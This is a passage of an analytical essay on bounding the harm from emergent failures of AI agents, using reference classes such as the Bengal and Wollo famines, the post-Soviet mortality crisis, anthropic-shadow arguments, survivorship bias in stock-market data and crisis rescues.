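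Someone who wants a high bound can compare agent failures with "encounters with a new kind of competitor". *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, matches 13 possible dangers of superintelligence with cases in which a similar pattern caused serious harm. The cases include Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire, invasive species on islands, and Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. They are fair evidence that the worries resemble things that have happened, which is what the essay aims to show. But they can't show how often such encounters end badly, because the essay includes only cases that did. Most introduced species, for instance, never become serious pests.

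Both choices can look reasonable to the people who make them. LessWrong's entry on the *inside outside view* describes a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson, who would base forecasts on classes of similar cases, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied that this leads to "reference class tennis". Each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own, and there is no rule for ending the exchange.

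### A selection procedure

One remedy is to set the rules for comparison before anyone knows what answer they will give. Green and Armstrong tested such a procedure on eight conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute over a dam. They asked experts to list as many similar past cases as they could, then rate how similar each one was. The researchers turned the ratings into forecasts themselves, using a mechanical rule. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using their own judgement and 28% for chance. The figure was 60% among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest. However, the test involved choosing among three to six possible outcomes, which is easier than estimating the size of an unprecedented disaster, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. The results are better evidence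 for rating cases before deriving a forecast than for any particular number.

Adapted to AI agents, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Describe the failure in question, including what the agents do, who uses them and which measure of harm applies.
2. List the causal features that would make it larger or smaller, such as the four above, and define each one.
3. List every class that shares at least one feature, without looking up any death tolls.
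4. Have several people score the classes on the features, and publish the scores.
5. Only then look up the worst cases and frequencies, and report the result for each class as well as for a weighted mixture.

The third and fourth steps are hard to follow honestly because everyone knows that the Black Death was worse than a flash crash. Green and Armstrong had a similar problem, since some of their experts might have known how the conflicts ended. They disguised the descriptions and discarded eight responses from people who recognised the case. An assessor could likewise describe the plague as "a self-copying process that spreads along trade routes over several years" and leave out the deaths.

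As a simple example, an assessor could give each class in the table one point for every feature it shares with AI agents. The eight classes would get 15 points in total, seven of them for the four deadliest (market famines, wars, epidemics and invasive species). So 47% of the points would go to classes whose worst case would kill roughly 10 million people or more today. That share is not the probability of such a disaster, because the worst case in each class is rare. Averaging the death tolls would also be misleading, because extinction alone would contribute 1.6 billion deaths and dominate the result.

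Doubling the weight of one feature changes the 47% to between 39% and 55%, depending on the feature. Removing invasive species, on the ground that they are only an analogy, lowers the 47% to 33%. Removing wars and epidemics as well lowers it to 11%. In this example, the choice of classes matters more than the weights, so an assessor should publish the reason for each exclusion and what the bound would be without that exclusion.

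## Deadly cases: market famines and the post-Soviet mortality crisis

A bound on deaths based only on recessions, blackouts and software outages would be too low, because economic failures without a single culprit have killed millions. Three such failures are the Bengal famine of 1943, the 1973 famine in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, and the rise in deaths as the Soviet Union broke up. Governments made choices in all three, so whether they count as emergent failures depends on how strictly one defines the term.

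### How people starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) built a theory of famine on the fact that people can starve even when the shops are full. He calls the goods that a person can legally obtain that person's entitlement. People can grow food, buy it with their earnings, receive it as a gift or claim it from the state, and they starve when these sources together yield too little.

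Someone who lives by selling one thing can obtain at most *F* = *q* × *p* ÷ *r* of food, where *q* is the amount sold, *p* its price and *r* the price of food. A labourer sells days of work, so *F* falls if he finds less work, his wage drops or food prices rise. Any of these can happen without a smaller harvest, since food prices also rise when richer people buy more food. For a farmer who eats his own rice, *p* equals *r*, so *F* is the size of his crop, and he can starve from a failed harvest but not from a price change.

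Sen reconstructed a labourer's position from wage and price records in Birbhum, a district of Bengal. Rice prices in the records are per seer, about two pounds.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.3 lb |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 lb |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.3 lb |
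| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4.2 lb |

Suppose the labourer supports a family of four who each need a pound of rice a day. In December 1941 a day's wage bought all their rice and left about a quarter for other things. By May 1943 his wage was 35% higher but bought only a third of the rice they needed. Labourers earned much of their income at planting and harvest, but saving it gave little protection. Ten rupees put aside in January 1943 would have bought 74 pounds of rice then but only 26 pounds in May.

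### Bengal, 1943

The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose about fivefold between December 1941 and August 1943. Sen attributes the early part of the rise to demand, because the supply of rice in 1942 was exceptionally high. India was at war with Japan, and the government paid for military construction partly by printing money. People with jobs in the war economy could outbid those without. Official schemes also guaranteed food to more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants. In March 1943 the government resumed buying rice for the city at market prices in the countryside, and rural prices then rose sharply.

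Meanwhile, a cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the winter harvest of 1942, and farmers and traders held back more rice than usual. The price had doubled in a year while credit in Calcutta cost about 7%, so storing rice looked very profitable. Families who bought early because they feared a shortage made the shortage worse for those who bought rice by the day. India's provinces similarly protected their own supplies by banning rice exports. Winter rice cost more than twice as much in Bengal as in neighbouring Orissa, but traders could not legally move it from Orissa to Bengal.

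The losses then spread to people outside the rice trade. Villagers who spent everything on rice stopped buying fish, milk and haircuts. By the summer of 1943, a haircut was worth less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941. Sen cites a survey of 386 villages in which 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of agricultural labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. The figure was 1.3% for peasants and sharecroppers, who had their own rice.

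Estimates of the death toll range from 1.5 million to more than 3 million. The lower figure comes from the official Famine Inquiry Commission, and the member who calculated it later thought it too low. *Demographic crisis*, an article in History Ireland, gives over 2 million. Sen prefers about 3 million, largely because he counts deaths until 1946. Malaria, cholera and smallpox kept killing people after the food crisis had eased. In his figures for West Bengal, 57% of the extra deaths registered between 1943 and 1946 came after 1943.

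The death rate peaked in December 1943, when Bengal was bringing in its largest harvest ever and a labourer's wage could again feed a family. An assessor who stopped counting when prices recovered would miss more than half of the deaths. An assessment of AI agents could likewise miss harm that continued after a pause stopped their trading, if people had already lost their savings, homes or health.

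### Whether Bengal had enough rice

Sen estimates that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After allowing for wheat and population growth, he estimates that Bengal still had about 9% more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941. According to the book chapter *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, later work has largely affirmed his position that an overall shortage of food does not explain famines.

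Several historians disagree about Bengal itself. In an exchange of letters with Sen, the historian Mark Tauger objects that Sen's harvest figures are mainly official forecasts, and adds that plant biologists believe the fungal disease caused a significant shortage. In another letter to The New York Review of Books, he points out that a table in Sen's book contains figures Sen had denied using. The book also includes a corrected series, but it too starts from official estimates. This is a serious weakness, because nobody realised how much damage the fungus had done until after the harvest.

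In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) tests the claim that traders caused the famine by hoarding rice. Searches should have found hoards that large. Officials searched the countryside in June 1943, and 2,850 of them visited 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days in August. They found just over 300,000 tons in the countryside, hardly any of it surplus, and practically no hoards in Calcutta. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Prices also fell less after the next harvest than they would have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. One leading merchant put the shortage at a million tons, or about a ninth of a normal year's crop.

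These searches are strong evidence against large secret stores, but weaker evidence against small reserves in millions of homes. If ten million families had each kept an extra 50 pounds, they would have held back more than 220,000 tons, but that is less than a quarter of the merchant's figure, so a real shortage seems likely. A shortage would have been dangerous because, by Ó Gráda's estimate, a normal crop provided barely enough to live on.

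But a shortage doesn't explain who died. The harvest fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two thirds of the extra deaths in the year from mid-1943 occurred in the east. Across the 24 districts Ó Gráda compared, the size of the crop loss did not help predict the rise in mortality. He accepts that this supports an entitlement approach, since the east normally depended on rice from elsewhere and markets failed to deliver it. *A relook at the Bengal Famine* (2008) suggests that the land market also helped push up food prices. The most plausible account is therefore that Bengal was short of rice, and that prices, transport and official priorities determined who went without.

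Wartime policy contributed to the famine. Officials removed boats that could carry more than ten people so that a possible Japanese invasion force could not use them, and this damaged fishing and river transport. They also took about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts. The war cabinet in London repeatedly refused to divert enough ships to bring in grain. In July 1943 it offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. Ó Gráda concludes that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities".

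Sen agrees that the government should have brought in more food, since breaking a famine requires public supplies whatever caused it. He adds that officials missed the warning signs because they were watching the total supply. In January 1943 the Viceroy, head of the British administration in India, wanted Bengal to send more rice to Ceylon even if Bengal went short. By then rural wages already bought far less rice than before. Officials who monitor AI agents could make a similar mistake by tracking the total volume of trade rather than who can still afford to take part.

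### Wollo, 1973

Food prices rose steeply in Bengal, but in Wollo people starved while prices hardly moved. The rains failed there in 1972 and again in early 1973. Sen estimates from an agricultural survey that Ethiopia lost at most about 7% of its crops, even assuming the worst-hit districts produced nothing. The famine of 1972–74, which was worst in Wollo, killed between 50,000 and 200,000 people in a country of 27 million.

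Wollo itself was short of food, but Sen disputes some observers' claim that poor roads kept more from arriving. He points out that the main north–south highway ran through the worst-affected area, and that starving people stopped cars on it to beg. If transport had been the obstacle, hungry buyers should have driven local prices up. But in Dessie, the province's main grain market, most prices in 1973 were within 10% of their average for the previous three years. Merchants even sent some food out of Wollo to Addis Ababa and Asmera.

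People starved because farmers had lost their food and their income at the same time. They had little to sell, and the price of their livestock fell because so many of them were selling. Farmers dismissed servants, and weavers and day labourers lost customers. Roads inside Wollo were poor, so transport may still have mattered in remote villages, but it can't explain the starvation beside the highway.

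Help came late because the government played down the famine. By November 1973, when the worst was over in Wollo, Ethiopia had distributed only 12,000 tonnes of grain. It received 126,000 tonnes from abroad over the next 13 months. Wollo and another northern province got 70% of the foreign grain, while Harerghe, where the famine was then at its height, got 8%.

The Bengal and Wollo famines show that no single price signal reliably warns of a market famine. If AI agents had triggered an automatic halt whenever food prices jumped, it might have taken effect in Bengal but would not have in Wollo.

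### The post-Soviet mortality crisis

Millions of people can also die early in an economic collapse without a famine. Russian men's life expectancy at birth fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, whereas life expectancy in the United States rose during the Great Depression. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam et al., 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths in the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia. Working-age men were the worst affected. Many of the deaths were from heart disease or external causes such as accidents and violence.

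Any such total depends on the death rate one treats as normal. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had lowered Russian mortality in the mid-1980s, so some of the later deaths may have been ones the campaign had delayed. The estimate of 7 million, if right, corresponds to about 10 million deaths at today's world population, similar to the upper estimate for Bengal.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to economic policy. The best-known study, *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, Lancet, 2009), compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It classed a country as a mass privatiser if at least a quarter of its large state enterprises passed to private owners within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for other reforms, income and starting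 conditions, the study found that these programmes were associated with a 12.8% rise in male mortality (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7%).

Stuckler and colleagues suggested that unemployment might link mass privatisation to mortality, because male unemployment rose by 56% with privatisation. They also found that membership of social organisations, such as clubs or churches, may have been protective, as the association between privatisation and mortality was no longer statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to one.

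Earle and Gehlbach (2011), in *Did Post-communist Privatization Increase Mortality?*, found that the Lancet study's correlation between privatisation and mortality depended on the method. They recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before policy could affect deaths, and accounted for each country's existing trend. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Gehlbach worked, any one of these changes greatly weakened the correlation, and any two reduced it to zero or made it negative. Earle and Gehlbach also found no effect when they compared Russian regions. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, reanalysed the Lancet study's data and also rejected its conclusion.

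The proposed link through unemployment also has problems. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle reports that privatised firms did not systematically cut more jobs than comparable state firms. The data cover nearly every manufacturing firm inherited from the socialist period in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. This is better evidence about jobs than national averages, but it doesn't rule out other ways privatisation could have harmed people, such as stress or the loss of services.

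Azarova and colleagues looked for such effects in 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of the towns, that employer was almost entirely privatised within two years. The researchers matched these with ten towns that had privatised more slowly but had been similar beforehand in income, health care, mortality and other respects. They asked residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives. Among about 12,000 men of working age, mortality between 1992 and 1998 was 13% higher in the fast-privatised towns, after adjustment for drinking, smoking, education and other differences.

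The confidence interval runs from 1% to 26%, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The study relies on relatives' memories of events about 20 years earlier, and King, Stuckler and McKee co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on the Lancet article. Its design is still stronger than that article's, because it compares similar towns within one country. It suggests that fast privatisation did some harm, but not that it caused most of the crisis. A 13% rise in death rates at every age would reduce life expectancy by at most about two years, whereas life expectancy for Russian men fell by six.

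Alcohol probably explains much of the rest. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) calls alcohol the key link between the economic transition and the deaths. It cites studies that attribute more than 40% of male deaths to hazardous drinking. Some men drank aftershave or antifreeze, which were cheaper than vodka.

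People may drink more when they lose their work or security, so alcohol and economic disruption are not necessarily rival explanations. Gugushvili and colleagues found that hazardous drinking varied with the speed of privatisation as well as with personal circumstances. If privatisation increased drinking, then adjusting for alcohol, as the study of 20 towns did, would hide part of privatisation's effect. But cheap alcohol and weak regulation could also have killed many people without any privatisation.

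### How emergent the cases were

The worst case depends heavily on how strictly we define "emergent". A strict definition would exclude any disaster in which a government's decision was essential. A loose one would include any disaster in which most of the harm came from many people reacting to one another, as long as nobody intended it.

The Bengal famine is emergent on the loose reading, because buyers, traders and provinces each protected themselves and together deprived others of food. Whether it is emergent on the strict reading depends partly on whether there was enough rice, which is disputed. If Sen is right that there was, the market caused most of the harm, although the government's spending and controls shaped the market. If Ó Gráda is right, the famine was much less emergent, because the war cabinet could have prevented it by sending ships and chose not to.

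The post-Soviet case is harder to classify. Governments chose to transform their economies, but they did not intend for men to drink antifreeze or for towns to lose their clinics. Some deaths also had little to do with interactions in the economy, so it would be wrong to count all 7 million as emergent. Even a tenth of them would correspond to about a million deaths today, or 4,000 times the official toll of the Texas blackout.

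Wollo comes closest to passing the strict test, since a drought started the famine and no policy was needed to keep food away. The government's main fault was failing to help. Scaled to today's population, the Ethiopian death toll would be about 100,000 to 400,000. The worst case therefore falls from roughly 10 million deaths under the loose reading to a few hundred thousand at most under the strict one. If failing to help also counts as an essential decision, Wollo fails the strict test too.

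Someone who wants a low bound might therefore prefer the strict reading, but it would also exclude most of the recessions that such a bound relies on. Governments and central banks made important choices in the Great Depression and in the financial crisis of 2007–09. An assessor who excludes Bengal because of official decisions can't also use the Depression as evidence that economic crises are survivable.

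The strict reading also produces a bound that covers few of the failures people worry about. Governments and companies will decide where AI agents may operate and how to respond when something goes wrong. Suppose agents trading grain drive up its price, several governments ban exports, and a million people starve. On the strict reading, this would not be an emergent failure, so it would not violate the bound, however low the bound was. The loose reading is therefore more useful, provided the assessor states what share of the deaths in each case came from interactions and how uncertain that estimate is.

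Bengal and Ethiopia were poor and the Soviet state was falling apart, which is a fair argument for a lower bound, but wealth alone may not be what protects people. Sen argues that rich countries avoid famine because social security gives unemployed people a claim on food, not because they are rich on average. The United States in the 1930s shows that mass unemployment can be survivable even with little social security, but falling food prices helped anyone who still had some income. Low death tolls in recessions therefore support only a conditional bound, which holds while people can still afford essentials or get them from the state.

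### Losing a claim on essentials

In all three cases, people lost their means of obtaining essentials while much of the system went on serving others. In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected. They had no legal right to the food, so the law was working as usual. Grain left Wollo for cities where people could pay for it. In Russian company towns, the main employer had often provided housing, health care and day care. Privatised companies stopped providing these services and local governments lacked the money to replace them properly, so workers could lose their families' health care even if they kept their jobs.

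AI agents could reproduce this pattern without malfunctioning. An agent that buys grain for a supermarket chain is supposed to outbid competitors, and an agent that manages a warehouse is supposed to release food only to paying customers. If such agents bid up prices beyond what poor households can afford, each would be working as intended and the market would still clear. The resulting deaths would barely reduce GDP because the people who died had spent so little, and a circuit breaker designed to catch errors might not trigger.

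## Correcting for crises missing from the record

Even a well-chosen set of past crises can make the danger look smaller than it is. A crisis that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Societies that fell apart often stopped keeping records, so the best statistics come from countries that did well. Those statistics also usually measure the losses that remained after governments intervened. Each problem needs a different correction, although philosophers disagree about whether to correct for the possibility of past extinction at all.

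### Crises that would have left no observers

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on the past will underestimate the deadliest hazards, because nobody can find in their own history a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. They call the possible histories hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts in a given million years with probability *P*, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q*. Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, and picture 1,000 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. In general, the share of inhabited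 planets with an eruption in their past is *PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They apply this to the argument that particle colliders are safe because Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic cosmic-ray collisions. In their view, Earth's survival should not reassure us, because we could not have observed anything else.

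In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. He imagines Jack, who lives many generations into Earth's history, knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to estimate how often they happen.

Suppose *Q* is 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. He compares the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

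- Among histories that people survive, a history with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- But people have a 39% chance of surviving all 11 generations if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and only a 0.14% chance if it is 1 in 2. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1.
- Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

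Jack would also have arrived at 72 to 1 by simply counting eruptions, as he might count heads in a series of coin flips. The two effects cancel exactly because, given *k* eruptions, the chance that people survived them all is *Q*ᵏ, whatever *P* is. Once Jack knows the count, survival therefore gives him no further evidence about *P*. The more general model by Ćirković and colleagues contains the same factor, so it also supports the ordinary estimate of how often disasters happen.

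The argument depends on Jack being able to treat his survival as evidence, even though he could not have observed the alternative. To defend this, Thomas introduces Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history from the safety of her own planet. Jill can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. She and Jack can know all the same facts about Earth, and the only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why the thought "I am Jack" should change anyone's estimate of volcanic activity.

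He also explains why the comparison with survivorship bias is misleading. Whether survival is informative depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their never having had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. It would be good evidence for the diet if the researcher had picked ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100.

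Toby Crisford, who made much the same case earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your own head, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you have reason to keep it for a second round. People who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for people who switch. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended the opposite view, withdrew his argument after this exchange, though he remained uneasy about pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

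The anthropic shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets, because somebody somewhere would then survive even if eruptions were common. Crisford finds that this works only if we reason as though we were drawn at random from observers at the same point in their planets' histories. He considers that choice arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. In the comments on a post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden considers a case with two planets and a broader set of observers. Survival lowers the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 38.5%, or to 35.7% under a rival rule. Another commenter, Trammell, attributes the small difference between the two results to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live, and Finnveden finds this persuasive.

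In the same comments, Will Howard objected that Jack would make worse decisions than Jill if he relied on his lucky record. He then simulated the choice, found that ordinary reasoning gave Jack the best strategy too, and retracted the objection.

Thomas's argument seems right here, at least without unusual assumptions about other worlds. An assessor should therefore not multiply historical rates by a factor such as 5.5. But a short run of luck is weak evidence for both Jill and Jack, so the assessor still has to consider how long the record is.

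### What humanity's age can bound

The record for natural hazards is very long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes using the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes drive a species extinct at a constant rate *μ* a year, it survives *t* years with probability *e*^(−*μt*). A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would give humanity only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the paper treats that rate as almost ruled out. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would give it a 10% chance, and the paper treats this as a lower but less certain upper bound. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, reduces this second bound to 1 in 870,000.

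These percentages describe how well each rate fits humanity's survival. Thomas notes that someone could still believe in a high rate if they had strong independent reasons for it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether selection could have distorted the result. A species might need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to study its past would find a long one. The team modelled this development in four ways. When science develops in a single chance step, the upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because the few species that develop science when extinction is frequent must do so unusually early, so they look back on a short history. If species typically lasted only 1,000 years, any that developed science would typically find a past of about 1,000 years.

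The bounds fail only if early development is nearly impossible, for example if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. Thomas thinks the bounds hold even then, because surviving such a long wait is evidence of a low extinction rate. The bounds also agree with evidence that is much less affected by selection. A high estimate of the extinction rate for a typical mammal species is 1.8 per million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

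The method works because asteroids and volcanoes threatened people throughout those 200,000 years, and it assumes that the danger has stayed constant or declined. New technology has no such history. If large populations of AI agents have been operating for three years, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3 ÷ 3, or 0.77 a year, which means up to a 54% chance of extinction within a year. It is reasonable to believe that the risk is lower than that, but the survival record provides almost no support for the belief.

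Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. By that estimate, if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious bound. They add that modern conditions can amplify natural hazards, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. Humanity's age also doesn't bound the risk of disasters short of extinction, since the Black Death happened within those 200,000 years.

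### Countries and periods with poor records

Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger problem for the upper-bound argument, because researchers often choose their cases from the survivors. Stock markets are the best-studied example. Economists used to estimate the long-run return on shares mostly from American data, which are unusually complete. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, assembled share prices for 39 markets, some going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than those of any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. At these rates, $1 grows over 75 years, without dividends, to about $23.50 in the United States and $1.80 in the median country.

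War, revolution or expropriation had closed some of the markets. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, compares ways of dealing with the gaps. A world index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year, while one that assumed failed markets had lost half their value rose by 4.74%. The data tend to end when losses are largest, since markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for markets that later recovered.

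Missing cases can change the estimated odds of a disaster far more than they change the average. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, used a total of about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries. They classified countries as developed by measures that people could have used at the time, and kept periods of hyperinflation, war and market closure that earlier researchers had often dropped. They estimated a 12.1% chance that someone who held shares for 30 years would lose money after inflation, compared with 1.2% using American data alone. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years. An investor who knew only the American record would have put the chance of a result that bad at 0.5%.

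Share prices are a poor measure of harm, and many of the worst losses came from wars, which mostly don't count as emergent failures. The United States may also have done well because of its institutions as well as luck. If so, its history is a fair guide to countries with similar institutions, but a poor guide to the world. A bound based on the country with the best data can misstate the chance of a bad outcome tenfold.

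An assessor can correct for missing crises by choosing countries without regard to their outcomes, keeping those with incomplete figures, and calculating the rate of severe crises under the best and worst assumptions about the gaps. Suppose that 36 of 40 countries have complete figures, and one of the 36 lost more than 30% of its output in a crisis. The complete figures give a rate of 1 in 36, or 2.8%. If none of the other four countries had such a loss, the rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If all four did, it is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. The result is therefore a range of 2.5% to 12.5%, unless other evidence, such as tax receipts or burial records, can narrow it.

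The gaps are much wider for earlier periods. Laeven and Valencia's database of banking crises begins in 1970, governments began publishing regular national accounts only in the 1930s and 1940s, and Steinhardt's list of catastrophes is sparser before 1500. When the palace societies of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, writing disappeared there for centuries, and no count of the dead survives.

These gaps weaken the premise that the record contains the worst event of its kind. If half of all crises are missing, and a crisis's size had no effect on whether anyone recorded it, there is a 50% chance that the worst one is missing. Large crises attract more chroniclers, which makes the worst one less likely to be missing, but the very largest may destroy the archives. The answer also depends on how harm is measured. The world of 1200 BC had perhaps 1% of today's population, so an unrecorded collapse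 then could not have killed as many people as the Second World War, but it could easily have killed a larger share of the people it affected.

### Losses that remained after a rescue

Even complete statistics usually show the harm a crisis did while people were fighting it. The American recession of 2007–09 cut real GDP by a little over 4% from peak to trough. In *The Financial Crisis*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimate that GDP would have fallen by close to 14% without the government's response in late 2008 and early 2009, which ranged from fiscal stimulus to tools that officials invented on the spot. They estimate that the economy would have shrunk for more than three years, over twice as long as it did, and that more than 17 million people would have lost their jobs, about twice the actual number.

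The 4% is an observed loss, and the 14% is an estimate of the uncontained loss, or the loss without the rescue. If Blinder and Zandi are right, the rescue prevented about 70% of the fall. Nobody can check this directly, and the 14% estimate depends on how much each policy helped. Economists who think stimulus does little would estimate a smaller uncontained loss. Still, a 14% fall is plausible, since American output fell by about 27% after 1929. It isn't a maximum, because even without the special measures, unemployment benefits and insurance for most depositors would have limited the loss.

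Officials can also make a crisis worse, as India's provincial governments did in 1943 by banning rice exports to one another. An estimate of the uncontained loss should therefore subtract the harm the response added and add back the harm it prevented. Making only one of these corrections would bias the estimate.

Some rescues keep a crisis out of the statistics. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together its creditors, who put in about $3.6 billion. No large loss of output followed, so a list of crises ranked by lost output would omit it. Such a list understates how often crises begin and how bad they could become.

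Observed losses support a bound that holds as long as somebody can mount a comparable rescue. Suppose that a financial crisis cuts output by 4% if the rescue works and by 14% if it doesn't, and that it fails one time in ten. The average loss is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14%, or 5%. That is only slightly higher than the 4% observed when the rescue works, but the worst case is three and a half times as bad. An assessor should report both the average and the worst case, along with the conditions for the rescue, such as who had the authority to act, how much time they had and what they could spend.

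### How far survival should shift belief

If survival counts as evidence, we can calculate how reassuring a record of survived crises should be. A crisis is terminal if it leaves nobody to record it. One hypothesis is that societies are fragile and 5% of major crises become terminal. The other is that they are robust and only 0.1% do. Someone who starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance and then learns that people survived *N* independent crises should multiply the odds on fragility by (0.95 ÷ 0.999)ᴺ.

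For the 51 catastrophes that Steinhardt counted since 1500, the multiplier is about 1/13, which lowers belief in fragility from 50% to 7% and the chance that the next crisis is terminal from 2.6% to about 0.45%. The table also covers a milder version of fragility, in which 1% of crises become terminal. In both cases, the alternative is that 0.1% do.

| Crises survived | Belief that 5% are terminal | Belief that 1% are terminal |
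|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 48% |
| 51 | 7% | 39% |
| 164 | 0.03% | 18% |

Someone who thinks survival is no evidence would stay at 50% in every row. On Thomas's view the record shifts belief, but 51 crises are too few to distinguish well between a 1% and a 0.1% risk. A 1% chance that a crisis is terminal would still be alarming if major crises came once a decade.

The last row uses the 164 banking crises in Laeven and Valencia's database, and it is far too reassuring. Many of those crises happened together, so they are not independent trials. A banking crisis in one country also had almost no way of killing everyone, so surviving one is weak evidence about crises that could. The results also depend on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave the 5% hypothesis a 10% chance would end up below 1% after 51 crises. Because people resisted many of these crises, the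 table applies most directly to future ones that they can still resist.

Estimates for AI agents need a further correction, because the hypothesis that best fits past crises may not describe the new system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that agent failures work so differently that past crises are no guide, in which case belief in the 5% hypothesis stays at 50%. Overall belief in it is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7%, or about 20%, and the chance that the next major crisis is terminal is about 1.1% instead of 0.45%. A longer list of survived crises could not lower belief in the 5% hypothesis below 15%, because that much comes from the possibility that the list is irrelevant.

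## Estimating losses larger than the worst on record

Even a complete record of past crises would show only the worst one so far, and a future crisis could be worse. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station for the highest wave on record, because Japan had no guideline on tsunamis when the company obtained permits for the plant, the last of them in 1972. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* (2011) gives that height as 3.1 metres, from a tsunami that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 13 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its cooling, and three reactors melted down.

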